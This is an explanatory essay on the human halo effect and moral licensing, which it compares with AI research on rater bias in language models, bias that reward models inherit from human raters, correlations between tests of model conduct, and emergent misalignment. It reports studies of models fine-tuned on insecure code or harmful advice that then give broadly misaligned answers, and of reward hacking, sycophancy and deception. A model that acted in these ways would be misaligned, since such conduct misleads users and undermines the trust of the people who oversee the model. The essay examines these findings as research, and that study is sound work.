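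Caringness was also among the 13 characteristics in the study, but it is not on the list of traits that rose with attractiveness in every region. That fits Eagly and colleagues' result for concern for others. Trustworthiness is on the list, which fits less well with their result for integrity, although a face that looks safe to approach may not suggest firm principles. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of the Attractiveness Halo Effect in Men and Women*, in which Brazilians and Germans judged 583 faces from both countries, supports the general order. It found strong halo effects overall, which were stronger for health and social competence than for intelligence and prosociality, the tendency to help others.

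Correlations across faces can still partly reflect true halo, since attractive people might really be more confident. Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *What is beautiful is still good*, avoided this by using a beauty filter, software that smooths the skin and reshapes the features in a photograph. They showed 2,748 people original and filtered versions of 462 faces, and nobody saw the same face in both versions. People seemed more attractive, intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy with the filter on. Real differences in intelligence cannot explain the higher intelligence ratings, because both photographs show the same person. But a filter changes a face in many ways at once, so some of the effect may come from looking younger or healthier.

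Some experiments have found that looks affect judgments of morality. *Attractiveness biases attributions of moral character, study finds* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2022) reports two such experiments by Christoph Klebl and colleagues, with 504 and 756 American participants. Attractiveness raised ratings of moral traits, such as fairness, more than ratings of non-moral ones. This seems to reverse Eagly and colleagues' ranking, but both findings could be true. The non-moral traits in the first experiment included being organized and strong, and attractiveness could affect ratings of fairness more than ratings of those traits while still affecting ratings of sociability most. The researchers also chose the most and least attractive faces in their collection, which would make even a weak effect easier to detect.

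Bocian, Szekely-Copîndean and colleagues (2025) measured sociability and morality in the same people in *Reevaluating the beautiful is moral stereotype*. They showed each participant one man's face and one woman's, either both highly attractive or both moderately so, and asked how ethical, principled, honest and trustworthy each person was. The highly attractive faces scored higher on these moral traits, by 0.30 standard deviations among 788 Americans and 0.34 among 1,913 Poles. In both countries, the effect was clear for women's faces but not statistically significant for men's.

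Attractiveness raised ratings of sociability more than ratings of moral character in both countries. On the 7-point scale, attractive faces gained 0.58 points for sociability and 0.28 for moral character in the United States, and 0.48 and 0.34 in Poland. Good looks seem to raise judgments of social skill fairly dependably, but judgments of integrity only sometimes and by less. The halo effect in people therefore seems uneven across judgments, so a network whose harmful conduct spread unevenly could still resemble it.

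### Three explanations

Thorndike's explanation was that the rater forms a general impression of someone as good or bad, which shifts every specific judgment in the same direction. If this is right, ratings should shift most on traits where one end is clearly better than the other, whatever the traits are about. The instructor experiment fits this explanation well, since looks and accents have no obvious connection with a policy on classroom discussion. The attractiveness research fits badly, because attractiveness raised ratings of integrity less than ratings of social skill. Few traits are as clearly good or bad as honesty, so a general impression should raise integrity ratings at least as much.

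Eagly and colleagues preferred an explanation based on inference. People have beliefs about which traits go together, called an implicit personality theory, and use them to infer other traits from a visible one. Someone may believe that attractive people get more practice at parties without believing that they keep more promises. (People also infer character from a single act, using their beliefs about motives.) On this account, a visible trait should change ratings only of the traits that the rater associates with it, and some of those ratings may become less favourable. A rater who thinks that beautiful people are vain should rate them as more vain, however good they otherwise seem. Bocian and colleagues looked for this in their American and Polish samples and found no difference in vanity, though they note that earlier researchers had found one.

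Raters should also rely less on inference when they have good direct evidence. The instructor experiment is therefore hard to explain by inference, because the raters had just listened to the accent for seven minutes and did not need a theory of personality to judge it. *Good conduct makes your face attractive* reports an effect in the opposite direction that is hard to explain for the same reason. Participants rated a person's face as more attractive when the person was described as honest, regardless of the person's clothes. They could see the face, so they did not need to infer its attractiveness from the person's honesty.

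In 1946, Solomon Asch suggested a different explanation, that people try to form a coherent picture of a whole person. He read students a list describing someone as intelligent, skilful, industrious, determined, practical and cautious. The list also included "warm" for one group and "cold" for another. The students then chose the trait in each pair of opposites that better suited the person. About nine in ten of the "warm" group chose "generous", compared with about one in ten of the "cold" group. Nearly everyone in both groups chose "honest" and "reliable".

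The general impression account does not easily explain the last result. Honesty ratings had no room to rise in the "warm" group, but they could easily have fallen in the "cold" group and hardly did. A later experiment, *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, told students before a lecture that the speaker was either warm or cold. Those who expected a warm speaker found him more sociable, humorous and humane, less irritable and ruthless, and a better teacher. Apart from teaching, these qualities mostly concern how someone treats other people, much like generosity in Asch's experiment.

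Asch thought that a trait's meaning depends on the person's other traits. In Nisbett and Wilson's example, we may imagine an impetuous person giving a surprise gift if they are also warm and friendly, but doing something closer to brawling if they are angry and hostile. A trait's meaning can change this way only if its description leaves room for interpretation, so the meanings of ambiguous traits should change more than those of clear ones.

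In the 1990s, Ziva Kunda and Paul Thagard turned this idea into a constraint-satisfaction model, a small network in which each unit stands for a trait or an observation. Traits that fit together support each other, traits that clash hold each other down, and the network adjusts until its values stop changing. Suppose a rater has evidence worth 1 that someone is warm and no evidence about generosity, and each trait passes on half its value to the other:

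warmth = 1 + 0.5 × generosity

generosity = 0 + 0.5 × warmth.

The values settle at 1.33 for warmth and 0.67 for generosity. If the rater then sees the person refuse to share a restaurant bill, and this counts as −1 for generosity, the values become 0.67 for warmth and −0.67 for generosity. Warmth has halved, although the evidence for it is the same. If the rater inferred generosity from warmth but not the reverse, warmth would have stayed at 1. A trait with no link to either, such as punctuality, would not change.

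A coherence model can therefore explain why the halo is selective, as the inference account does, and also why judging someone honest can make them seem better looking. It also implies that the students who saw the cold instructor were partly right that his accent contributed to their dislike. Once they disliked him, his accent would have grated more, which would have made them dislike him further. But this flexibility comes from the model's links between traits, and a researcher who chooses those links after seeing which ratings changed can fit almost any result. The model makes a real prediction only if someone has measured beforehand which traits people think go together.

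Bocian and colleagues' results suggest that more than one of these processes is at work. In both the American and the Polish samples, participants who liked a face more also judged the person more moral. When the researchers controlled for liking, sociability and vanity, attractiveness no longer predicted moral judgments of women's faces, which points towards a general impression. But judgments of sociability still strongly predicted moral judgments after the same adjustment, as expected if people infer one trait from another or try to keep their judgments of different traits consistent. Both findings are correlational, and the part of the effect that passed through liking alone was small. In the American sample, that part was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded participants with unusual combinations of answers.

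## Whether networks have a general good-or-bad factor

AI researchers use the word "halo" for several things besides the human effect. A language model that marks essays or prices jewellery may let an irrelevant quality sway its ratings. The people who rate a model's answers may also show a halo effect, which training can pass on to the model. A network might also have a general good-or-bad quality that affects all its conduct, so that training it on one kind of misconduct makes the rest worse. Only this general quality would produce value spread in the strict sense. Biased ratings are not evidence of it, just as a manager's tendency to overrate likeable employees doesn't show that the manager is especially good or bad.

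### Models as biased raters

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, gave a language model two business models and asked which was more likely to succeed. They then added a sentence naming a backer, who was either the investor Peter Thiel, the entrepreneur Elon Musk or, as the unknown name, Saeid Kazemi, one of the researchers. They collected 20 answers for each. Each famous name moved the answers by 12 to 13 percentage points compared with the unknown one.

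The researchers call this a halo effect, but a famous backer can bring money and contacts, which help a business succeed. Asking which description was better written would have been a cleaner test. The study also used only one pair of business models, so the repeated answers show little beyond how the model treats that pair. Restructuring the clauses of the question without changing its meaning moved the answers by 8 to 28 points.

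In *Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, Lee (2026) photographed the same necklace, which had cost $2.43, in four settings: with a blazer against a wood-panelled wall, at a party, with casual clothes in a recycling yard, and lying flat with nobody in the picture. Four models estimated its price in about 10 separate sessions per photograph. All four gave prices 1.9 to 3.3 times as high for the blazer photograph as for the flat one. They disagreed about the other settings. GPT-5.6 gave its highest prices for the party photograph, while Kimi K3 gave lower prices for the yard photograph than for the flat one.

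Comparing the estimates with the real price overstates the effect of the formal setting. Kimi K3's typical estimate for the formal photograph was about 43 times the necklace's real price, but its estimate for the flat photograph was already 18.7 times that price. The formal setting accounts for only a factor of 2.3.

Lee also described the settings in words, without a picture. All six models tested gave prices 2.2 to 3.9 times as high for the formal description as for the yard description, although the two descriptions also mentioned different earrings. Telling the models to ignore clothing and setting lowered the formal-to-yard ratio for Claude Fable 5 from 3.3 to 2.6 and had no clear effect on the others. The experiment used one necklace and one wearer, and the photographs differed in lighting and pose as well as clothes. Formally dressed people probably wear more expensive jewellery on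 average, so a higher price may be a reasonable guess when a model cannot identify the metal.

Neither study compared the models with people, but *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) did so for essay marking, where a model gives separate marks for qualities such as organization and style. Correlated marks may reflect true halo, so Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that allowed for each essay's quality and each rater's severity, then measured the remaining correlation. Across the AI judges, the median remaining correlation was 0.19 on one set of English essays and 0.37 on another. For the trained human raters, the figures were 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second.

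An earlier comparison, which used different essays for models and people, had given the opposite result, and Sunkavalli considers the question open. In a separate test, six of the cheaper models marked each quality in its own request, and the median remaining correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. About half of the halo seems to arise within a single answer, perhaps because each mark influences the ones that follow.

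### Halo that comes from human raters

Models could also learn such biases from people. Developers often ask people to compare or rate a model's answers, train a second network (a reward model) to predict those judgements, and then train the first model to produce answers that score well. If raters mistake confidence for accuracy, the reward model will learn to favour confident answers, and the first model will learn to produce them.

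*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gave early evidence that one quality of an answer can affect how raters judge another. The researchers asked crowdworkers to mark specific kinds of error in models' answers, and sometimes showed them an answer written for a different request. The mismatch made these answers irrelevant but not less accurate, yet the crowdworkers reported more factual errors in them. The researchers also instructed models to sound either authoritative or unsure, and themselves checked a sample of the answers for factual errors. The crowdworkers missed more of these errors when the answer sounded authoritative.

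Hosking and colleagues found what they called preliminary evidence that training passes this bias on. Llama 2, which had learned from a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality, but the models also differed in many other ways.

Researchers studying image generators have since traced a similar bias through every stage. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026), 47 people ranked sets of four faces. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but two in each set were photographs of real people. Of those two, participants tended to rank the one they found more attractive higher, even when told to judge image quality. They rated attractiveness only after ranking the faces, so the ranking may have influenced the rating. The researchers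 also assumed that the real photographs were of similar quality, without checking.

Mannering and colleagues tested reward models by using software to alter 40 facial attributes, one at a time, in 100 pictures. In four of five reward models trained on human preferences, attractiveness correlated with the score more strongly than any other attribute, at 0.49 to 0.68. Attractiveness was not among the five strongest attributes for CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions and was the starting point for many of these reward models. The bias therefore probably comes from the preference data.

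The researchers also fine-tuned two image generators to score well on such reward models, and the generators' faces became more attractive, younger and more often female. In another experiment, they prompted PixArt-α, an image generator, for an unattractive face and used a reward model to steer the result. Another network's estimate of the faces' average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

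The reward model favoured attractive faces throughout, and the generator learned what it was rewarded for, so this is not value spread in the strict sense. If a model learns a halo effect from human ratings, its resemblance to people is also unsurprising and is not evidence of a shared mechanism. Knowing human psychology could still help a developer predict the bias, but inspecting the ratings would be more direct.

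Rater halo cannot fully explain emergent misalignment, because Betley and colleagues also found misaligned answers in a model that had no safety training. Inheritance from ordinary text is harder to rule out, because people wrote most of that text, and characters in it who do one bad thing often do others.

### Correlations between tests of conduct

If models differ in general goodness, those that do well on one test of conduct should tend to do well on others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, looked for this pattern in 13 OpenAI models and 33 tests. The tests covered deception, health advice, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and other conduct. The average correlation between two tests was 0.107, which is weak but higher than chance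 would likely produce. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the models, 95% of the averages fell between -0.019 and 0.029.

If each test score combines one general factor with influences specific to that test, and the factor accounts for the same share of the variance in every test, then the correlation between any two tests equals that share. A correlation of about 0.11 would therefore mean that the general factor explains about 11% of the variance between models on a typical test. Noisy tests would lower the correlations, so the real share could be somewhat higher.

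The researchers also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most across models. This combination, called the first component, accounted for 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in shuffled data. The shuffled figures are high because accidental patterns are common with only 13 models.

The figure of 28.2% may seem to conflict with an average correlation of 0.107, but the first component need not weight all tests equally. If we standardize 33 scores with an average correlation of r and give them equal weights, the combination accounts for this share of the variance:

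(1 + 32r)/33.

If all 33 tests were equally correlated, at the average of 0.107, the first component would explain about 13% of the variance. This figure is approximate because the researchers averaged rank correlations. The first component actually explains about twice as much, so some tests must contribute to it far more than others. Tests of deception, factual accuracy, health advice and harmful sycophancy all contribute. The component looks more like a large cluster of related tests than a quality that affects all 33 alike.

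The cluster has some predictive value. Jagadeesh and colleagues calculated the first component from 32 tests and used it to predict how the models would rank on the remaining one. Over all 33 tests, the average correlation between prediction and result was 0.288. It fell to 0.165 after they adjusted for ability in science, mathematics and programming, but stayed above the range expected by chance, so general ability explains only part of the pattern.

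All 13 models come from OpenAI, and many are successive versions. If the company worked on deception and health advice during the same period, both scores would rise together even if neither affected the other. Only an intervention can show whether changing one kind of behavior changes another, and the same team found that training on beneficial behavior improved scores on 44 of 53 other tests.

A wider sample of models also gives little support for a single factor. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 models from many developers on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance but fitted the correlations poorly. Three factors explained 77% and fitted much better. These percentages are higher than OpenAI's partly because the study used only eight benchmarks, five of which tested whether models refuse harmful requests.

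Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated (correlation 0.01). Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse more of the harmless requests that looked dangerous, so strictness is not quite the same as goodness.

Refusal seems to be a general tendency across many kinds of harmful request. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that a single dimension explained most of the differences between models in how they refused such requests. However, Betley and colleagues' results with jailbroken models suggest that this dimension does not underlie emergent misalignment.

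In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), training that favours consistent answers reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy. The proposed reason is that a hack usually works on only one task, while agreeing with the user works almost everywhere, so training for consistency doesn't remove it. If a single factor controlled both behaviours, they would have increased or decreased together. A weaker common factor could still exist, since this training may act mainly on what is specific to each behaviour.

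### The dispute over a shared direction

A common factor might be easier to find inside a network. To look for one, researchers record a fine-tuned model's activity during misaligned answers and during aligned ones, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a misalignment direction. If v is this direction, scaled to length 1, and h is a pattern of activity, researchers can remove the direction by replacing h with

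h' = h − (h · v)v.

This deletes the part of h that points along v and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model then gives fewer misaligned answers, the direction was probably contributing to them.

Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025 that models trained on different harmful datasets converge on nearly the same direction. As Li and colleagues report, the cosine similarities were mostly above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1. That looked like good evidence for a general factor. But the datasets were alike in form, and Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a wider range of training data:

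| Training data compared | Model | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | -0.04 |
| Risky financial advice and insecure code | Olmo | 0.18 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | Qwen | -0.12 |

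Training a model on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a liking for recorder solos, produces almost the same direction as training it on dangerous medical advice. Rewriting the same medical advice as code changes the direction much more than switching to the unpopular tastes does. The form of the training data therefore seems to matter at least as much as how harmful it is.

Li and colleagues then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which had given misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own direction lowered that rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. If both directions represented one general tendency to misbehave, removing either should have made the medical model safer.

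The insecure-code direction might be a poor estimate, especially if the code-trained model gave few misaligned answers to average. That could explain a similarity near zero but does not readily explain why the rate more than tripled. Removing an unrelated direction might have disrupted whatever was holding back harmful answers. The rate counts only answers that are both coherent and misaligned, so part of the increase could also come from better coherence. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on one direction for every model, but it does not show what the insecure-code direction represents.

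Evidence for shared machinery is better among models trained on advice. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, by how far they pushed the model's activity along the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings had been unrelated, even one such overlap would have been very unlikely.

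The heads also affected the copies' behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with that of the same heads in the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial copy and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports copy. When they replaced other heads from the same layers instead, the rates averaged 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%. Moving the output of the three shared heads from one copy to another reproduced most of the original effect on which answers the model favoured, though in one case only a little over half.

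These tests used only nine prompts, and all three copies came from the same original model. None of the copies was trained on insecure code, so the shared heads may be specific to harmful advice rather than involved in misconduct generally.

### How general the factor is

The evidence better supports several factors, each covering a family of related behaviours such as refusing requests or giving harmful advice, than a single factor covering all conduct. Training on insecure code is the hardest case to explain with a single factor, because it seems to cause misalignment through different internal changes than training on bad advice does. A developer who finds a direction that suppresses misalignment in one model therefore needs to test it again on models with different training data.

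This counts against the version of the halo analogy in which one general impression shifts every judgment equally. It is compatible with a selective version, like the human halo that raises ratings of sociability more than ratings of integrity. Researchers could use a selective halo to make predictions only if they measured which kinds of conduct go together before training a model. Across OpenAI's models, scores for beneficial traits correlated at 0.85 with one test of factual accuracy and at 0.84 with one test of deception, but at only about 0.25 with the average test. If those correlations reflect links within a model, training on beneficial traits should improve those two tests more than most others. A failed prediction could also mean that the links were accidental, because the correlations come from only 13 models.

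## How one moral act affects the next in people

Two kinds of conduct can occur together without either causing the other, as may be the case in OpenAI's tests of its models. To find out whether one act changes the next, psychologists run a two-step experiment. They randomly assign some people to do something good or bad, or to recall or imagine doing it, and give a control group a neutral task. Everyone then gets another chance to behave well or badly. Because assignment is random, a reliable difference between the groups in the second step must come from the first task.

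In the experiment, a good first act can lead people to behave worse than the control group (licensing) or better (positive consistency). A bad first act can lead them to behave better than the control group (compensation) or worse (negative consistency). Negative consistency looks most like what happened to the insecure-code models.

Without a control group, an experiment can't show whether a good deed or a bad deed changed people's later behavior. Suppose people who recall a good deed donate $4 on average and people who recall a bad deed donate $6. If a control group donates $6, the good deed has licensed people to give less. If it donates $4, the bad deed has led people to compensate by giving more, and the good deed has had no effect. In *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, Mullen and Monin (2016) found many experiments in this literature without a control group,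 which they call "donut" designs because the middle is missing.

### Credentials against a charge of prejudice

*Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) brought licensing to wide attention. In its first experiment, Princeton students judged whether five statements about women were right or wrong. One group read statements about "most" women, such as that most women are not really smart. A second group read statements about "some" women, which were harder to reject. On average, the first group rejected 4.15 of the five statements and the second rejected 2.49.

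The students then imagined hiring a sales representative for a cement company, a job that required hard bargaining with builders, and said whether it suited one sex better. On a 7-point scale, 4 meant no preference and higher numbers meant a preference for a man. Men who had judged the "most" statements averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 for men who had judged the "some" statements and 4.6 for men who had seen neither. Women averaged about 4.4 in every group. Another 39 men read the statements but rated only how ambiguous they were, and for them the wording made no difference. So the men in the main experiment were probably responding to their own rejection of sexism, not merely to having read sexist remarks.

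In the second experiment, 132 students first chose among five applicants for a consulting job. The strongest applicant was a white woman, a Black man or a white man, depending on the group, so choosing the woman or the Black man took no special goodwill. Even so, students in those two groups later leaned more towards a man for the cement job, or a white officer for a police force with racist members, than students in the white man group did (4.8 versus 4.4).

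Monin and Miller wanted to know whether the students were protecting their reputation or their opinion of themselves. In a third experiment, with 30 students, some answered the police question for a new experimenter who would not know whom they had chosen earlier. These students averaged 4.8, compared with 4.9 for students who had the same experimenter throughout and 4.2 for students without credentials. Monin and Miller concluded that credentials work at least partly on a person's self-image. With about ten students in each group, however, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between having one experimenter and having two.

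It is also debatable how bad the second act was, because both scenarios described a workplace that might be hostile to a woman or a Black officer, which gave students a respectable reason for their preference. Monin and Miller argue that credentials make people more comfortable expressing such a preference but do not increase their desire to express it, which would mean that licensing changes behaviour but not values.

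### A foot in the door

Evidence for positive consistency is older. *Compliance without pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966) tested the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone makes a small request before a larger one. Researchers visited homes in Palo Alto, California, and asked residents either to display a small sign or to sign a petition. Each request concerned either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, different researchers asked the same residents and a control group to put up a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign that would hide most of the front of the house.

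Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* reports that fewer than 20% of the control group agreed to the later request, compared with 76% of residents first asked to display a small safe-driving sign. In the other three groups, where the first request differed from the later one in subject, task or both, 47% agreed. The first request therefore increased agreement even when the two requests had little in common, but the effect was stronger when both subject and task matched.

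These percentages include people who refused the small request. Macmillan Learning finds this surprising in a classic demonstration of how agreeing once leads to agreeing again, but leaving those people out would have exaggerated the effect, because people who agree to a small request are probably more obliging to begin with than the control group as a whole.

In the other experiment in the same paper, Freedman and Fraser asked women to let five or six men spend two hours in their homes listing household products. Among women who had been asked in an earlier call to answer a few survey questions, including those who refused, 52.8% said yes. The figure was 33.3% when the caller had asked whether they would answer the questions but never put them, 27.8% when the caller had only described the organization, and 22% when there had been no earlier call. Doing the small favour seems to have increased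 agreement more than promising it did.

### Credits, credentials and self-perception

Three theories could explain such results. In the moral credits theory, people keep something like a bank account of how moral they are. A good act puts them above the level at which they feel comfortable, so they feel free to lapse, and a bad act puts them below it, so they want to make amends. The theory predicts both licensing and compensation, with more compensation after a worse act. One kind of good deed can license another kind of lapse. The theory's supporters make an exception for a blatant wrong in the same area as the good deed, because that would look hypocritical.

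In the moral credentials theory, a good act changes how people interpret the next one. Someone who has just hired a woman can see a later preference for a man as a judgment about the job rather than as prejudice. This should work only if the second act is ambiguous and in the same area, so hiring a woman would not make theft look innocent. *Moral self-licensing* (Merritt, Effron and Monin, 2010) describes the general idea as a form of security, in which people who are confident that their record shows compassion or a lack of prejudice worry less about feeling or appearing immoral.

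Psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory predicts that people will act consistently with what they have done before. People learn what they are like partly by observing what they do, and then act accordingly. A woman who has answered a stranger's survey may conclude that she is a helpful person. The effect should be stronger when the two acts are similar and when the first took effort, because an act that takes effort is stronger evidence of what the person is like. An act done under instruction is weaker evidence. The theory applies equally to bad acts, so someone who has cheated may conclude that honesty is not very important to them.

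The credentials theory and self-perception theory make opposite predictions from nearly the same inference. A student who thinks "I am not sexist" might then feel free to prefer a man, as the credentials theory predicts, or feel bound to keep treating women fairly, as self-perception theory predicts.

### When licensing should give way to consistency

Mullen and Monin sorted the proposed conditions into five themes: how abstractly people think about the first act, whether they see it as progress or as commitment, identification, reflection on their values, and ambiguity. They concluded that people are more likely to be consistent when they think abstractly about how the act relates to their values. Licensing is more likely when people think concretely about what they have accomplished, as long as the second act doesn't openly threaten an identity they cherish. For example, after a week of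 recycling, the thought "I have done my share" would favor licensing, while "I care about the environment" would favor consistency.

*Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, 2024) lists findings that recent good deeds led to licensing and distant ones to consistency, and that good deeds requiring no sacrifice led to licensing while those requiring one led to consistency. In an experiment, Gert Cornelissen and colleagues found a similar split for bad acts. People who recalled a past wrong in terms of abstract moral values then cheated more and shared less money than a control group, while those who thought about its immediate consequences cheated less and shared more.

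The evidence for these conditions is weaker than the list suggests. Mullen and Monin found almost no studies with significant consistency under one condition and significant balancing (licensing or compensation) under the other. Usually the two conditions differed from each other, but at least one did not clearly differ from the control group. Some findings have also failed to replicate. When Amanda Rotella and Pat Barclay repeated an experiment in which recalling a recent good deed had reduced donations, people who recalled a good deed gave more than those who recalled a bad or neutral one.

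The same writing task has produced opposite results. Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who wrote a story about themselves using words such as "generous" then donated less, an effect called moral licensing. In the same year, Karl Aquino and colleagues reported that this task made people more helpful. Sachdeva's comparisons had only 14 to 17 people per group. In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014), Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues repeated them with 105 and 150 Dutch students and then 940 Americans, and found no licensing in any of the three studies. Americans who wrote about their bad traits did donate more than the control group, a compensation effect, but they were no more cooperative in an imagined business decision. The task may partly explain the inconsistent results, because around half the participants did not write about themselves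 as instructed, or used the words to deny having the traits.

### How the evidence for licensing shrank

Psychologists compare results from different experiments using an effect size, d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.87 means that a randomly chosen person from the licensed group behaves worse than a randomly chosen control 73% of the time. The figure is 59% for a d of 0.31 and 54% for a d of 0.15. If there were no effect, it would be 50%.

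*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an average effect size of 0.31. A study needs about 160 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, but the average study had only about 81 people in total. Effects were also larger in published studies than in unpublished ones, a sign of publication bias. If journals mostly publish significant results, and small studies reach significance only when they overestimate the effect, the average of published results will be too high.

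Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, applied two corrections for publication bias. The first fits a line to the studies' effects plotted against their standard errors, which are larger in smaller studies, and takes the effect where the standard error is zero. If small studies with a standard error of 0.3 averaged an effect of 0.5 and larger ones with a standard error of 0.1 averaged 0.2, the line would give an effect of 0.05 for a study of unlimited size. In the licensing studies, this correction reduced the average effect to -0.05, which does not differ reliably from zero. The second correction estimates how much more likely significant results are to be published than nonsignificant ones and adjusts the average, which reduced the effect to 0.18. Kuper and Bott think the first estimate may be too low and the second too high.

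A direct replication doesn't need such corrections. Many laboratories jointly repeated Monin and Miller's test with 3,286 participants and found an effect of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. This supports a small licensing effect in this task, but detecting it reliably would take about 700 people per group. Most experiments that tried to establish when licensing happens were far too small to do so.

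### Licensing in front of an audience

*Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why so many replications failed. Licensing appears to depend on being observed, and many recent experiments took place online, where people may feel that nobody is watching. Across 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, the average effect size was 0.65 when participants were observed and 0.13 when they were not. Correcting for publication bias reduced these to 0.51 and -0.01. The data from observed participants were about nine times as likely if licensing exists as if it does not, while the data from unobserved participants were about nine times as likely if it does not.

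The researchers had predicted the difference in licensing between experiments with and without an observer, which makes it more credible. They had also predicted less licensing when the second act was unambiguously wrong, and that prediction failed. However, the experiments with an observer may differ from the others in other ways that affect licensing. A stronger test would randomly assign people within one large experiment to act with or without an observer.

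The result seems to contradict Monin and Miller's third experiment, in which licensing persisted when the audience changed. But those students still expected an experimenter to read their answers, so they weren't acting in private. It is unclear why credentials would help with a reader who didn't know about them. If reputation turns out to be the main cause, people who show licensing are taking advantage of an audience that already thinks well of them, and their values haven't changed.

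### All four outcomes compared

Besides suffering from publication bias, the earlier meta-analyses included only experiments in which researchers had predicted licensing, so they left out most of the evidence for consistency. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) included any experiment with the two-step design, random assignment and a neutral control group. Its two analyses covered good first acts (217 effects, 31,242 participants) and bad first acts (132 effects, 14,443 participants).

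A positive effect size means that people switched from good behaviour to bad or from bad to good, and a negative one means that they carried on as they had begun. So -0.44 after a good act is a fairly large increase in good behaviour. The effect sizes are Hedges' g, which is d with a small adjustment for sample size.

Over all the experiments that began with a good act, the average was 0.04, or practically nothing. This average conceals opposite results in different kinds of experiment:

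| First act | Second opportunity | Average effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | To do something bad, such as cheat | 0.25 | Licensing |
| Good | To do something good, outside foot-in-the-door studies | 0.03 | No reliable effect |
| Good | To grant a second, larger request for help | -0.44 | Positive consistency |
| Bad | To do something good, such as donate | 0.27 | Compensation |
| Bad | To do something bad | -0.02 | No reliable effect |

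People who had done a good deed were thus somewhat more willing to do something wrong, but no less willing to do something else good. Ferguson and colleagues mention that this may be because cheating usually brings a reward. Someone who wants the money has a motive to look for an excuse, and a recent good deed provides one. Declining to donate saves only a little money or effort, so it may be less tempting.

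Publication bias again casts doubt on the licensing result. For experiments that offered a chance to do something bad, the line through the effects was

expected effect = -0.04 + 1.34 × standard error.

The standard error is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the number of participants. For 80 participants, the median in these experiments, it is about 0.22, and the expected effect is 0.26, almost exactly the average in the table. For 3,286 participants, it is about 0.035, and the expected effect is 0.01. But the replication of that size found an effect of 0.15, so the line probably corrects too much. The other correction method also reduced licensing to about zero. Ferguson and colleagues warn that both methods can overcorrect when experiments are small and vary widely, and they treat 0.25 as an upper limit.

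Compensation fell to -0.01 with one correction and 0.12 with the other. The effect is also hard to interpret, because some of these experiments count refusing a large request for help as the bad act. A person who refuses a large request and then grants a smaller one may be repaying the other person for backing down. Still, failures to help and actual wrongs led to nearly the same compensation, 0.27 and 0.25, so these refusals can't explain the whole effect. In one of the studies of actual wrongs, from 1969, people who believed they had given someone painful electric shocks were more likely to volunteer for an environmental campaign.

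Positive consistency was the most robust effect, estimated at -0.47 after the one correction that suggested any bias. But it appeared reliably only in foot-in-the-door studies, which ask people for a small act of help and then a larger one. Most of these studies are old and small, and Ferguson and colleagues knew of no large replication. The result supports the claim that helping leads to more helping, but it is poor evidence that one good act makes a person better in general.

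No condition reliably produced negative consistency, in which one bad act leads to another. This is the human pattern that most resembles emergent misalignment, and it has the least support. But the result isn't strong evidence that the pattern never occurs, since only 18 of the 132 effects came from experiments in which people who had done something bad could do something else bad. The 95% confidence interval ran from -0.28 to 0.24, so a modest effect in either direction is possible.

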